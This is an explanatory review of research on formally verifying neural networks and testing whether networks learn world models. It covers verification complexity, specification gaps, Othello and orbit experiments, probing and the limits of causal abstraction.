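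This is because small transformers of this kind can count extremely far. For every n, Bergsträßer and colleagues construct one whose size grows only polynomially with n but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) tokens. For n = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ tokens. Any feasible test would find only rejected texts, even though the transformer accepts some. No machine could process a text that long, so the example matters more for theory than for deployed models. The problem's complexity drops to NEXPTIME if every layer attends only to earlier positions and always breaks ties in favour of the leftmost one. Bergsträßer and colleagues propose searching for other subclasses that can't build such large counters.

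| Network | Numbers and text length | Does any input give the chosen output? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Exact numbers, fixed number of inputs | NP-complete |
| Hardmax transformer | Exact numbers, any length | Undecidable |
| Hardmax transformer | Length limit written as n marks | NP-complete |
| Hardmax transformer | Length limit written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Transformer with arbitrary position encoding | Fixed-width numbers, any length | Decidable but NEXPTIME-hard |
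| Two-layer softmax transformer | Growing precision, any length | Undecidable |
| Transformer that copies from one position | Fixed-width numbers, any length | EXPSPACE-complete |

*Checking Leakage Witnesses* probably has the result closest to deployed models, which have both a length limit and finite arithmetic. It shows that under both restrictions, proving that no input produces a forbidden output is as hard as proving that a 3SAT problem has no solution. This holds even for a model with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLP layers.

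Switching to a state space model, which reads text one token at a time and updates a state of fixed size, doesn't solve the problem either. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) proves that satisfiability is undecidable for these models in general, but decidable under two practical restrictions.

### The embedding gap

Even a verifier with unlimited time would need a specification, and people usually want one about the domain, such as that a car stays on the road or stops at a stop sign. But a verifier proves statements about the numbers that enter and leave the network. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical method for connecting the domain to these numbers.

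Their example is a car on a straight road six metres wide, in a changing crosswind. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line, and a small network reads the current and previous measurements and recommends a change in sideways velocity. The aim is to prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres.

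The proof has three parts. First, Daggitt and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Agda that the car stays on the road if its controller obeys a certain rule. Whenever the current and previous measurements are both within 3.25 metres of the centre, the controller's output, plus twice the current measurement, minus the previous one, must stay between −1.25 and 1.25. Second, a verifier must prove that the trained network meets a condition on its raw inputs and outputs. Third, there must be a proof that this condition implies the rule.

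The two conditions look quite different because the program rescales each measurement from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1 before the network receives it. For example, 3.25 metres becomes (3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.90625. If x₀ and x₁ are the rescaled current and previous measurements and y is the output, the rule becomes 2.75 < 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y < 5.25. A reader who saw only this line could not tell that it was about a road, or notice if one of the numbers was wrong.

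Existing tools handle the connecting part badly. Verifiers can't analyse arbitrary conversion code. Proof assistants can, but a user would have to write out the raw condition by hand, which may involve tens of thousands of inputs for larger networks. Developers therefore tend to write the specification three times (for training, the verifier and the proof assistant) and rely on their own judgement that the versions mean the same thing. The Vehicle tool lets them write it once, in metres, and generates the other versions. For the car, it produces two queries for the verifier Marabou, one for each side of the inequality.

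This works because the conversion from metres to inputs is a formula. For a stop sign, the conversion runs through sunlight, rain, dirt, viewing angle and a camera, and nobody can write down which arrays of pixels it could produce. In the VNN-COMP benchmark with generated pictures of a road, the specification can be in terms of distance, but the proof then covers only pictures that the generating network can produce. The more common substitute is a robustness specification for a single photograph. (Specifications in ordinary language have a gap of their own, since a sentence and its translation into logic may not mean the same thing.)

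### Violations that are not mistakes

Robustness is an imperfect substitute, and *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measures one way it fails. Suppose a verifier finds a slightly altered picture of a 0 that the network labels as a 6. If the altered picture also looks like a 6 to a person, the network has violated its specification without making what a person would call a mistake.

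The researchers ran α,β-CROWN on six networks from VNN-COMP, three for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and three for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They used 1,000 random images from each dataset and allowed each pixel to change by up to 3% of its range. For the digits, they also tested changes of up to 5%. Asking an expert about thousands of counterexamples was impractical, so they used a panel of other classifiers instead, nine for digits and 13 for photographs. They counted a label as acceptable if about 30% of the panel assigned it. By this standard, 265 of the 5,551 counterexamples were not real mistakes.

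They then checked the panel's verdicts by hand for one network per dataset, at the 3% setting:

| Dataset | Counterexamples | Not real mistakes, according to the panel | Not real mistakes, checked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 695 | 48 (6.9%) | 79 (11.4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 615 | 12 (2.0%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The panel missed 44 of the 79 harmless cases among the digits, so it was a poor expert. The hand check is also limited, since it covers two small networks and relies on the researchers' own judgement of ambiguous pictures. Still, about nine in ten violations were real mistakes even for the digits, so a robustness specification is a reasonable approximation there. The study didn't check for the opposite error, in which a network is certified as robust because it still outputs "0" for a picture that has come to look like a 6.

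Afzal and colleagues also tried a looser specification, which lets the network give any label the panel accepts for the original image. On the same digit network, the share of harmless violations fell to 22 of 682 (3.2%), and the number of certified images rose from 294 to 307. But this specification depends on nine other networks that nobody has verified, so part of the original problem has moved into the specification.

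### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious answer to the specification problem is to describe the relevant part of the world mathematically and prove safety within that description. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out this programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which defines a Guaranteed Safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of the system's environment rather than a structure inside the network. It should cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification. The guarantee is that the system meets the specification with respect to this model, and it can take weaker forms than a full proof.

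Daggitt and colleagues' car is a small example. The world model is the equations for the wind, the sensor and the car's movement, the specification is that the car never leaves the road, and Agda and Marabou together are the verifier. The car also illustrates the main objection, made by Andrew Dickson in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that the proof is only as good as the world model. If a gust changes the wind speed by 2 in one time step, or the road is icy, the theorem remains true but the car may still leave the road.

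The objection predates the proposal. *Research Priorities* observed in 2016 that proofs about ordinary software assume a fixed and known machine, while AI systems, especially robots, act in environments their designers only partly know. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the stronger claim that nobody can reliably connect an agent's actions to their results in the world, because no complete physical model of the world exists.

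Dalrymple and colleagues offer a partial reply in their proposal. A world model doesn't have to be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. A proof that a car will stay on the road doesn't require a model of its passengers. Where the designers are unsure, they can make the model pessimistic, for example by assuming the wind can shift by 2 instead of 1, or use several models at once. The British research agency ARIA has funded work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme.

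The reply is convincing for systems whose designers can list everything that matters. Even there, pessimism has a drawback, since a controller that is safe in moderate wind may have no safety proof once the model allows strong wind. But a pessimistic model only widens the range of variables that someone thought to include. The car's model has a variable for wind but none for ice, so no assumption about wind can account for ice. For an assistant that writes text to millions of people, the world model would have to include how those people respond and what they do next. Nobody knows how to write equations for that, or how to check that a proposed set errs on the safe side.

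## How can behaviour show whether a network has learned its domain's states?

The rules of a board game already provide a mathematical model of its world. Researchers can train a network on records of games without giving it the rules, then compare its outputs with what the rules allow. This comparison doesn't require a theory of what the network's activations mean.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues turn this comparison into a precise test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They treat the domain as a finite automaton, like the two-state machine that carries ones in addition. A sequence of moves is valid if the automaton can follow it from the starting state. The network has recovered the automaton if, after every valid sequence, it can generate all the valid continuations and no others.

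### Telling two rooms apart

Suppose a corridor has five rooms, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. A walker starts in room 1 and moves left (L) or right (R), and the state is the walker's current room. Only R is legal in room 1 and only L in room 5, but both are legal in rooms 2, 3 and 4. A network is trained on records of these walks, which contain the moves but not the room numbers. If the network fails to distinguish room 3 from room 2, a test that checks only whether its next move is legal can't detect the error, because the same moves are legal in both rooms.

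LL is the shortest sequence of moves that distinguishes room 2 from room 3. It is possible from room 3, where it leads to room 1, but not from room 2, where the first L leads to room 1 and the second runs into the wall.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, guarantees that such a sequence always exists. Two sequences are equivalent if every continuation is valid after both of them or after neither. By the theorem, a finite automaton can describe the domain only if the sequences fall into finitely many groups of equivalent sequences, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each group. For any two of its states, therefore, at least one continuation is valid from one but not the other. In the corridor, the valid walks form five groups, one per room. A state can thus be defined purely by behaviour, since being in room 3 means having a particular set of possible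 walks ahead.

Checking single moves can be misleading because the sequence that separates two states can be very long. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is legal if the column still has space. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board. But if the board has 1,000 rows, each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of states with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%. In those states, every move the model could make is legal.

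Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the automaton if it allows exactly the right next moves after every valid sequence. A network can be right 99% of the time without having recovered 99% of the automaton, as the Connect-4 model shows.

### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues measure how well a network separates two states by looking at the boundary between them. The boundary is the set of continuations that are valid from the first state but become invalid from the second at the last move. For room 3 against room 2, the boundary sequences of up to four moves are LL, LRLL and RLLL. A walker who starts in room 2 and follows any of these hits the left wall on the last move.

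A network has a boundary of its own, made up of continuations that it accepts after a path to room 3 and rejects after a path to room 2. Two scores compare it with the true boundary:

- **Boundary recall** is the share of the true boundary that the network gets right, by accepting the sequence after the first path and rejecting it after the second.
- **Boundary precision** is the share of the network's boundary that really does separate the two states in that direction.

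Suppose a network accepts LL, LRLL, RLLL and RR after a path to room 3. After a path to room 2, it correctly rejects LL, but it wrongly accepts LRLL and RLLL and wrongly rejects RR, which is possible from both rooms. Counting only these sequences, the true boundary is LL, LRLL and RLLL, and the network's boundary is LL and RR. They share only LL, so the network's recall is 1/3 and its precision is 1/2. The Connect-4 model accepts every sequence after every path, so its recall is 0 for every pair of different states.

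The distinction metric averages these scores over many pairs of different states. The compression metric uses pairs of paths that lead to the same state. In the corridor, RRL and RLR both end in room 2, so no continuation should separate them and the true boundary is empty. A network scores 1 for such a pair if no continuation separates the two paths, and 0 otherwise.

Trained networks give almost every token some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted only if the network gives each of its moves a probability above 1%. Checking every continuation would take far too long, so for compression they sample 30 from the network after one path of a pair and check whether it also accepts them after the other. The pair fails if the network rejects any of them. Sampling more continuations could only lower the score.

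The cut-off is the weakest part of the method. If a move has a probability of 1.1% after one path and 0.9% after the other, the pair fails, even though the network behaves almost identically. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) criticise the cut-off as arbitrary and propose a test for chess that doesn't need one. An opponent plays only legal moves and tries to steer the network into a position where the reply it rates most probable is illegal. The test found illegal moves by all 24 networks they trained, including some that played legally more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary test games.

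### Othello and seating puzzles

In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so the game suits the compression metric well. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing transformers, one trained on lists of moves from championship games and the other on lists from synthetic games. The two had looked similar on earlier tests, which checked whether the predicted next move was legal and whether a probe could read the board from the activations.

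| Measure | Trained on championship games | Trained on synthetic games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Legal games, no detours | 100% | 100% |
| Legal games, 1% random detours | 66% | 99% |
| Legal games, 10% random detours | 5% | 97% |

The last three rows come from a different test, in which the researchers sometimes replaced the network's move with another legal one, called a detour. With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, a 60-move game has about a 45% chance of containing at least one. The championship network failed in 34% of games at that rate, so a single detour was probably enough to make it fail in most of the games that contained one.

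The compression score of zero is harder to interpret. Strong players avoid bad moves, so a network trained on their games learns to give them a low probability even when they are legal, and the metric counts them as rejected. Some of the championship network's errors may therefore reflect what it learned about strategy or about how experts reach a position, rather than mistakes about the board. But this can't explain the failures after detours, because the network made illegal moves there.

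The researchers also adapted the metrics to general-purpose language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. Each statement, such as "A is in seat 1", rules out some arrangements, and the state is the set of arrangements that remain. For instance, "A is in seat 1" and "B is in seat 2" leave the same single arrangement as "B is in seat 2" and "C is in seat 3". A model that tracks the state should therefore classify the same further statements as possible after either pair. The researchers compared these results with task accuracy, which is how often the model solved puzzles whose statements determined every seat.

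| Model | Task accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle but had a compression score of only 0.21. (The paper's text puts every model below 40% on compression, but its table gives 0.53 for the larger Qwen model.)

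That gap is real, but the scoring exaggerates it. The researchers tried five further statements for each state and failed the state if any two verdicts were inconsistent. A model that got 16% of verdicts wrong at random would also score about 0.21. So GPT-4 may have had no consistent picture of the possible arrangements, or it may have had one and got about one verdict in six wrong.

These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and their scores are a poor guide to what current language models can do. Newer compression results exist for small networks trained on a single domain. For example, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) reports a compression score of 0.65 for a standard network trained on taxi rides, and 0.71 for one also trained to predict its own next internal state. Both networks scored 100% on the test of single next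 moves.

### Learning a new task

The compression and distinction tests use the task a network was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead test how a network learns something new from very few examples. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill in what the examples leave open in one way rather than another. If a network has learned the states of the corridor, it should quickly learn new facts about rooms. The researchers call their test an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read activations as an ordinary probe does.

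In the version for finite automata, the test goes as follows:

1. Assign 0 or 1 to each state at random.
2. Take 100 example sequences and label each one with the value of the state it ends in.
3. Fine-tune the network on these examples, meaning continue its training on them, and record its predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random values, starting from the original network each time, until there are 100 fine-tuned versions.

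If room 3 has the value 1 and the examples include a walk to room 3, a network that uses rooms should predict 1 for every other walk to room 3. If the examples include no walk to room 4, either 0 or 1 is a reasonable prediction for that room, so the test measures two other properties instead of accuracy. A network respects states if it gives the same prediction for sequences that end in the same state, and it distinguishes states if it doesn't consistently give the same prediction for sequences that end in different states. Both scores are needed because a network that always predicts 0 respects states perfectly but distinguishes none of them.

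Vafa and colleagues ran this test on Othello and on a five-position corridor with an extra "stay" move. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. The untrained networks in the table had random weights before fine-tuning. The LSTM is an older kind of network that updates a fixed-size memory after each token.

| Domain | Network | Respects states | Distinguishes states |
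|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Corridor | Transformer, trained on walks | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Corridor | LSTM, trained on walks | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Othello | Transformer, untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello | Transformer, trained on games | 0.70 | 0.62 |

In the five-position corridor, every trained network's preferred move was always legal, but the transformer often gave different predictions for two walks that ended at the same position. Training on Othello games didn't make the transformer's predictions any more consistent across games that reached the same board position, and it made the transformer worse at distinguishing different positions.

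This seems to conflict with the near-perfect compression score of the synthetic Othello network. The results may differ because the networks are different, but a network could also use the board to choose legal moves and still rely on other features when it learns a new task. The set of allowed next moves may be one such feature, since in both domains predictions for different states were more alike when the states allowed the same next moves. In the corridor, this means that the networks tended to lump together rooms 2, 3 and 4, which a test of single moves can't separate.

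Fine-tuning changes the network, so a poor score is evidence about how the network learns, and only indirectly about how it computed its original outputs. The scores do seem to matter in practice, since the networks tested on Othello that had better scores also did better when fine-tuned on new questions about the board, such as which colour had more discs.

### Planetary orbits

The best-known use of the inductive bias probe concerns the motion of planets. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

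They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals, which gave 20 billion tokens of training data. Each coordinate became one of 7,000 tokens, covering the range from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun). A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

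In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Because these quantities are continuous, the researchers adapted the test. They created 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the correct output was a linear function of the state, and fine-tuned the transformer separately on each one. Its predictions poorly matched those of a model that was given the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

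They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet. When they gave it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, it predicted the force poorly at the rest. With a larger set of 10,000 simulated systems, they looked for the law its predictions followed using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Under the correct law, force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Across five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law every time for a model that had access to the true state.

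A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit and so can't be worked out from its positions, which could have made the task unfair. To allow for this in the force experiment, the researchers included two force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the main test with pairs of bodies of comparable mass, and the result was nearly the same.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) give a more damaging reply in *From Kepler to Newton*. They argue that the problem lies in how the coordinates were turned into tokens. Each of the 7,000 tokens starts with a random list of numbers, so the network initially has no information that token 3,500 is next to token 3,501. In the published network, they found that the best linear readout of a coordinate from its token had an R² of only about 0.86. A network that represents positions this imprecisely would struggle to calculate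 distances, let alone forces.

They then trained transformers on simpler simulations, with one planet at a time and coordinates given as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, probes could read the shape of the ellipse from the activations almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, probes could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

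Both kinds of network predicted orbits, and those given more past positions were more accurate. This weakens any general conclusion that transformers can't learn Newtonian quantities from orbits. But it doesn't overturn the original result for the original network. A probe can also find the force in a network's activations even if the network can't use it well for a new task.

### Objects out of view

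A state should also persist while the output doesn't show it. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, tested this on 23 video generators of the kind developers often call world models because they simulate scenes. In one test, the first frame shows a cat on a bedroom floor, and in the prompt it jumps onto the bed. The camera turns away and then back. If the generator has kept track of the event, the cat should be on the bed.

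The researchers generated 9,600 videos using 25 types of scene. Some events moved an object, while others changed it in place, for example by folding it or tipping it over. In 2,073 videos, the object left the view and came back clearly enough to judge. Another AI model scored the videos by answering yes-or-no questions about them, and the researchers checked its scores against 2,547 human judgements.

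Among generators that brought the object back often enough to give a reliable average, scores for its state ranged from 0.445 to 0.695 out of 1. A common error was to show the object just as it was when the camera turned away, as if the event had paused. Larger models weren't reliably better. In one family, the score fell from 0.66 at 1.3 billion parameters to 0.62 at 14 billion. Changes in place were harder to get right than movements. Gen3C, which brought objects back in 73% of its videos, scored 0.71 for objects that had moved and 0.56 for objects that had changed without moving.

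Lu and colleagues conclude that the generators don't keep a scene developing while it is out of view. The examples support this, but the averages are less clear. Gen3C scored only 0.56 for the state of objects while they were still visible, lower than its overall score of 0.64 for objects that had returned. Most generators with enough returns also scored lower on visible objects. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because they cover different sets of videos. Still, they suggest that the generators often get the event wrong even in full view, so many of the failures have little to do with the camera looking away.

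### One failure, several possible causes

An illegal move, like a verifier's counterexample, proves that the network's outputs don't always follow the rules, but it doesn't show what went wrong inside the network.

Suppose the corridor network accepts LL after a path to room 2. It might be unable to tell rooms 2 and 3 apart. It might represent all five rooms but track the room incorrectly on certain paths. Or it might track the room correctly, while the later layers that choose a move misuse that information. All three networks would make the same mistake, but only the first lacks the domain's states. Sometimes the cause may simply be the length of the sequence. Many of Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks became unreliable once a game ran longer than any in their training data.

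Success is ambiguous too, as Liu and colleagues' two kinds of orbit network show.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside a network that was trained on taxi rides and fails the compression test. They used pairs of routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. In all 146 pairs they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, they could read the correct intersection from the activations after both routes. When they kept the routes the same and moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The activations still gave the correct intersection after both routes in 99.8% of cases, so the network was making its mistakes later in the ride.

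## What do tests of a network's internal activations show?

Activations can contain evidence that doesn't show in a network's behaviour, as they did in Beckmann and colleagues' taxi network. Probing is the weakest test for such evidence, and intervening on the activations is a stronger one. Causal abstraction is stricter still, because it requires many interventions to have exactly the effects that matching interventions have on an explicit algorithm.

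### Probes and their controls

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A non-linear probe is a small network, so it can combine activations in ways that a weighted sum can't. Suppose two activations, p and t, are each either +1 or −1, and the probe has to detect whether they are equal. No linear probe can classify all four cases correctly. But ReLU(p + t) + ReLU(−p − t) is 2 when they are equal and 0 when they differ, so a non-linear probe with two neurons can classify them all.

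A more powerful probe's success is harder to interpret, because the probe may have computed the fact itself instead of reading it from the activations. Researchers use two controls. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which every word gets a random label ("cat" might always be 1 and "run" always 2) and the same probe learns to predict the labels. The labels mean nothing, so a high score shows that the probe can memorise. The other control is to train the probe on an untrained network with random weights. Its activations still carry a lot of information about the input, so the score shows how much the probe can do without anything the network would learn in training.

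Neither control shows whether the network uses the information. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, compared probe results with a model's outputs. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, to write plans for two standard puzzles. The goal in Blocksworld is to build a given stack of blocks by moving one block at a time, and the goal in Logistics is to deliver packages by plane. An action is valid only if its preconditions hold, so a valid plan can't include picking up a block that has another on top of it.

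Some models learned from optimal plans, some from random sequences of valid actions, and some from such sequences that never return to an earlier state. On new puzzles of the same size, at least 97% of the plans from each group were valid. Emami and colleagues then stopped each plan at a random step and listed every possible next action, valid or not. Linear probes separated the valid actions from the invalid ones almost perfectly in all models. The researchers also checked whether the model gave every valid action a higher average token probability than every invalid one. The table gives the share of plans that passed this check.

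| Training plans | Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% | 82% |
| Random, no repeated states | 36% | 33% |
| Optimal | 9% | 4% |

The models trained on optimal plans probably score so low because their training data contained only good moves, as did the championship games used to train the Othello network. The two measures also use different evidence. The probe reads activations from the tokens of the proposed action, while each output probability is a prediction made before the model processes the token being predicted. A model's activations could therefore encode that an action is invalid after the model has processed it, even if the model did not give the action a low probability beforehand.

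Probe accuracy also did little to predict how well the models would solve harder puzzles. With six blocks, one more than in training, the models trained on ordinary random plans never reached the goal, while those trained on optimal plans reached it 59% of the time, yet probes for valid actions still worked well on all the models. In puzzles of the training size, probes detected perfectly whether the robot arm was empty, but were much less accurate about which block was on which. Emami and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so their results don't show whether the models use the information the probes found.

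### Editing an Othello board

The best-known intervention on a world model is in *Emergent World Representations*, which Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues published in 2023. They used synthetic games to train the Othello network that Vafa and colleagues later tested. For each of the 64 squares, they trained a probe to predict from the network's activations whether the square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong about a fifth of the time. Non-linear probes were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% on a network with random weights. Training had therefore made the board much easier to read.

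They then tested whether the network used this board. Partway through a game, they picked a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They repeated the edit in later layers, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from about 2.7 to about 0.1. It worked just as well for boards that can't occur in any legal game. A network that had only memorised which moves tend to follow which would not be expected to predict the right moves for those boards.

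The linear probes had failed because of how the researchers labelled the discs. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes could then read the board almost perfectly, and pushing the activations along a probe's direction was enough to change a disc in the network's representation of the board.

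For a disc on an Othello board, let p be +1 if the disc is "mine" (it belongs to the player about to move) and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when p and t are equal, and a linear probe can't test for that equality. The network doesn't need to compute it either, because the rules of Othello are the same for both players. A failed linear probe may therefore mean only that the researcher tested for the wrong variable.

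The edits show that the later layers respond to the board, but not how the network updates the board after each move or whether its intermediate steps match any particular method.

### Swapping an intermediate result

Causal abstraction tests a complete hypothesis about how a network computes its output. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes a + b and then adds c. An algorithm that first computes b + c and then adds a would give the same output on every ordinary input. An interchange intervention can distinguish the two by running the network on two inputs and copying the intermediate result from one run into the other. For example, let the first input be (1, 2, 3) and the second be (4, 5, 7). If the network computes a + b first, the first run receives 4 + 5 = 9 from the second, keeps its own c = 3, and should output 12 instead of 6. If the network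 computes b + c first, the first run receives 5 + 7 = 12, keeps its own a = 1, and should output 13.

Copying a + b from one run to another requires finding where the network represents it. Suppose the network has two neurons, h₁ = a + b + 2c and h₂ = a + b, and outputs (h₁ + h₂)/2. In the original run, a + b = 3 and c = 3, and in the run being copied from, a + b = 9. Copying only h₂ gives (9 + 9)/2 = 9, because h₁ still contains the old value of a + b. A researcher can instead describe the same activations with new coordinates, u = h₂ = a + b and v = h₁ − h₂ = 2c. Copying u and keeping v gives u = 9 and v = 6, which convert back to h₁ = 15 and h₂ = 9. The output is then 12, the output expected under the hypothesis.

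An alignment map converts activations into new coordinates. It must be reversible so that the network can continue from the edited activations. Researchers train the map on many pairs of inputs using distributed alignment search. They then measure interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a result of this kind for a task that psychologists have used with children and chimpanzees. The network receives two pairs of objects. The objects in each pair are either the same or different, and the network must say whether the two pairs match in this respect. The hypothesis is that it judges each pair separately and then compares the judgements. An earlier study led by Geiger could not match these judgements to individual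 neurons or groups of neurons, but found them after rotating the coordinates used to describe the network's activations.

The test can also reject a hypothesis. In the example network, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce identical activations in the two neurons, although b + c is 5 for the first input and 4 for the second. No map could recover b + c from those activations, so the test rejects the rival algorithm.

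### Any algorithm, any network

That rejection depends on the network having lost some information about its input. Large networks may lose none, and then the choice of map becomes critical. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that meets five conditions:

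1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output, with no ties.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
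5. The network already solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights and exact arithmetic almost certainly meets the second one.

The proof constructs a map that itself performs the algorithm's computation. The second condition ensures that the activations at any layer identify the input. There are far more real numbers than inputs, so the map can rewrite the activations in new coordinates, each of which identifies the whole input by itself. Any coordinate can then represent any variable. If the hypothesized algorithm uses a + b, the map's designer picks a coordinate and uses a table to look up a + b for each input. Without a swap, the map converts the coordinates back to the original activations, and the network gives its usual correct answer.

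A swap combines coordinates from two different inputs, and no ordinary input produces that combination, so the map can send it to any unused activations. For the swap above, these can be activations that make the network output 12 or, to support the rival algorithm, activations that make it output 13. The third condition guarantees that suitable activations exist, and there are infinitely many of them, so the map never has to use the same ones twice. The map can therefore match either algorithm perfectly without revealing anything about how the network adds.

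The proof doesn't establish whether training can find such a map. Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, using sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient. The algorithm's only intermediate variable records whether the giver is named first or second. With a non-linear map, the researchers reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. Those models can't do the task, so the map had presumably learned it instead. They also don't meet the fifth condition, so the theorem doesn't cover this result.

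On the same-or-different task, the most powerful map reached only just over 80% for a random network, where guessing gives about 50%. For one of the three algorithms tested on that task, the score stayed near 50% even after the network was trained. In the language task, the map also failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in its training data, which makes it look much more like a memorised table than a description of the model.

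### Which maps to allow

The most common solution is to allow only linear maps, which can't hold an arbitrary lookup table. In the Pythia experiment, linear maps came close to a perfect score only for the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training. But some networks store information non-linearly, and a linear map would miss part of that structure. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that represent a symbol by a vector's direction and the symbol's position in a sequence by the vector's length.

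Linear maps can also find mechanisms that aren't there. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, searched for a carry in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit additions right. Copying the carry from 18 + 11, which has none, into 27 + 64, which has one, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone did not produce such changes reliably. A rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates did, including on sums that the researchers had not used for training. They then deleted those two dimensions from the activations. Accuracy on ordinary additions barely moved, from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly seems to need them. (Models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this is strong evidence but not proof.)

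A simplified version shows how the map creates this effect. Let p be an activation that is +1 when there is a carry and −1 when there isn't, and suppose that no later layer reads it. Let q be another activation that is normally 0, and suppose that later layers add 10q to the answer. Let the map's coordinates be u = p and v = q − p/2. The sum 27 + 64 has a carry, so u is 1 and v is −1/2. Copying u = −1 from 18 + 11 and keeping v makes q equal to v + u/2 = −1, so the answer falls by 10. Copying u from a sum with a carry into one without raises the answer by 10, and copying between two sums of the same type changes nothing. The test succeeds every time, although only the map connects p with q.

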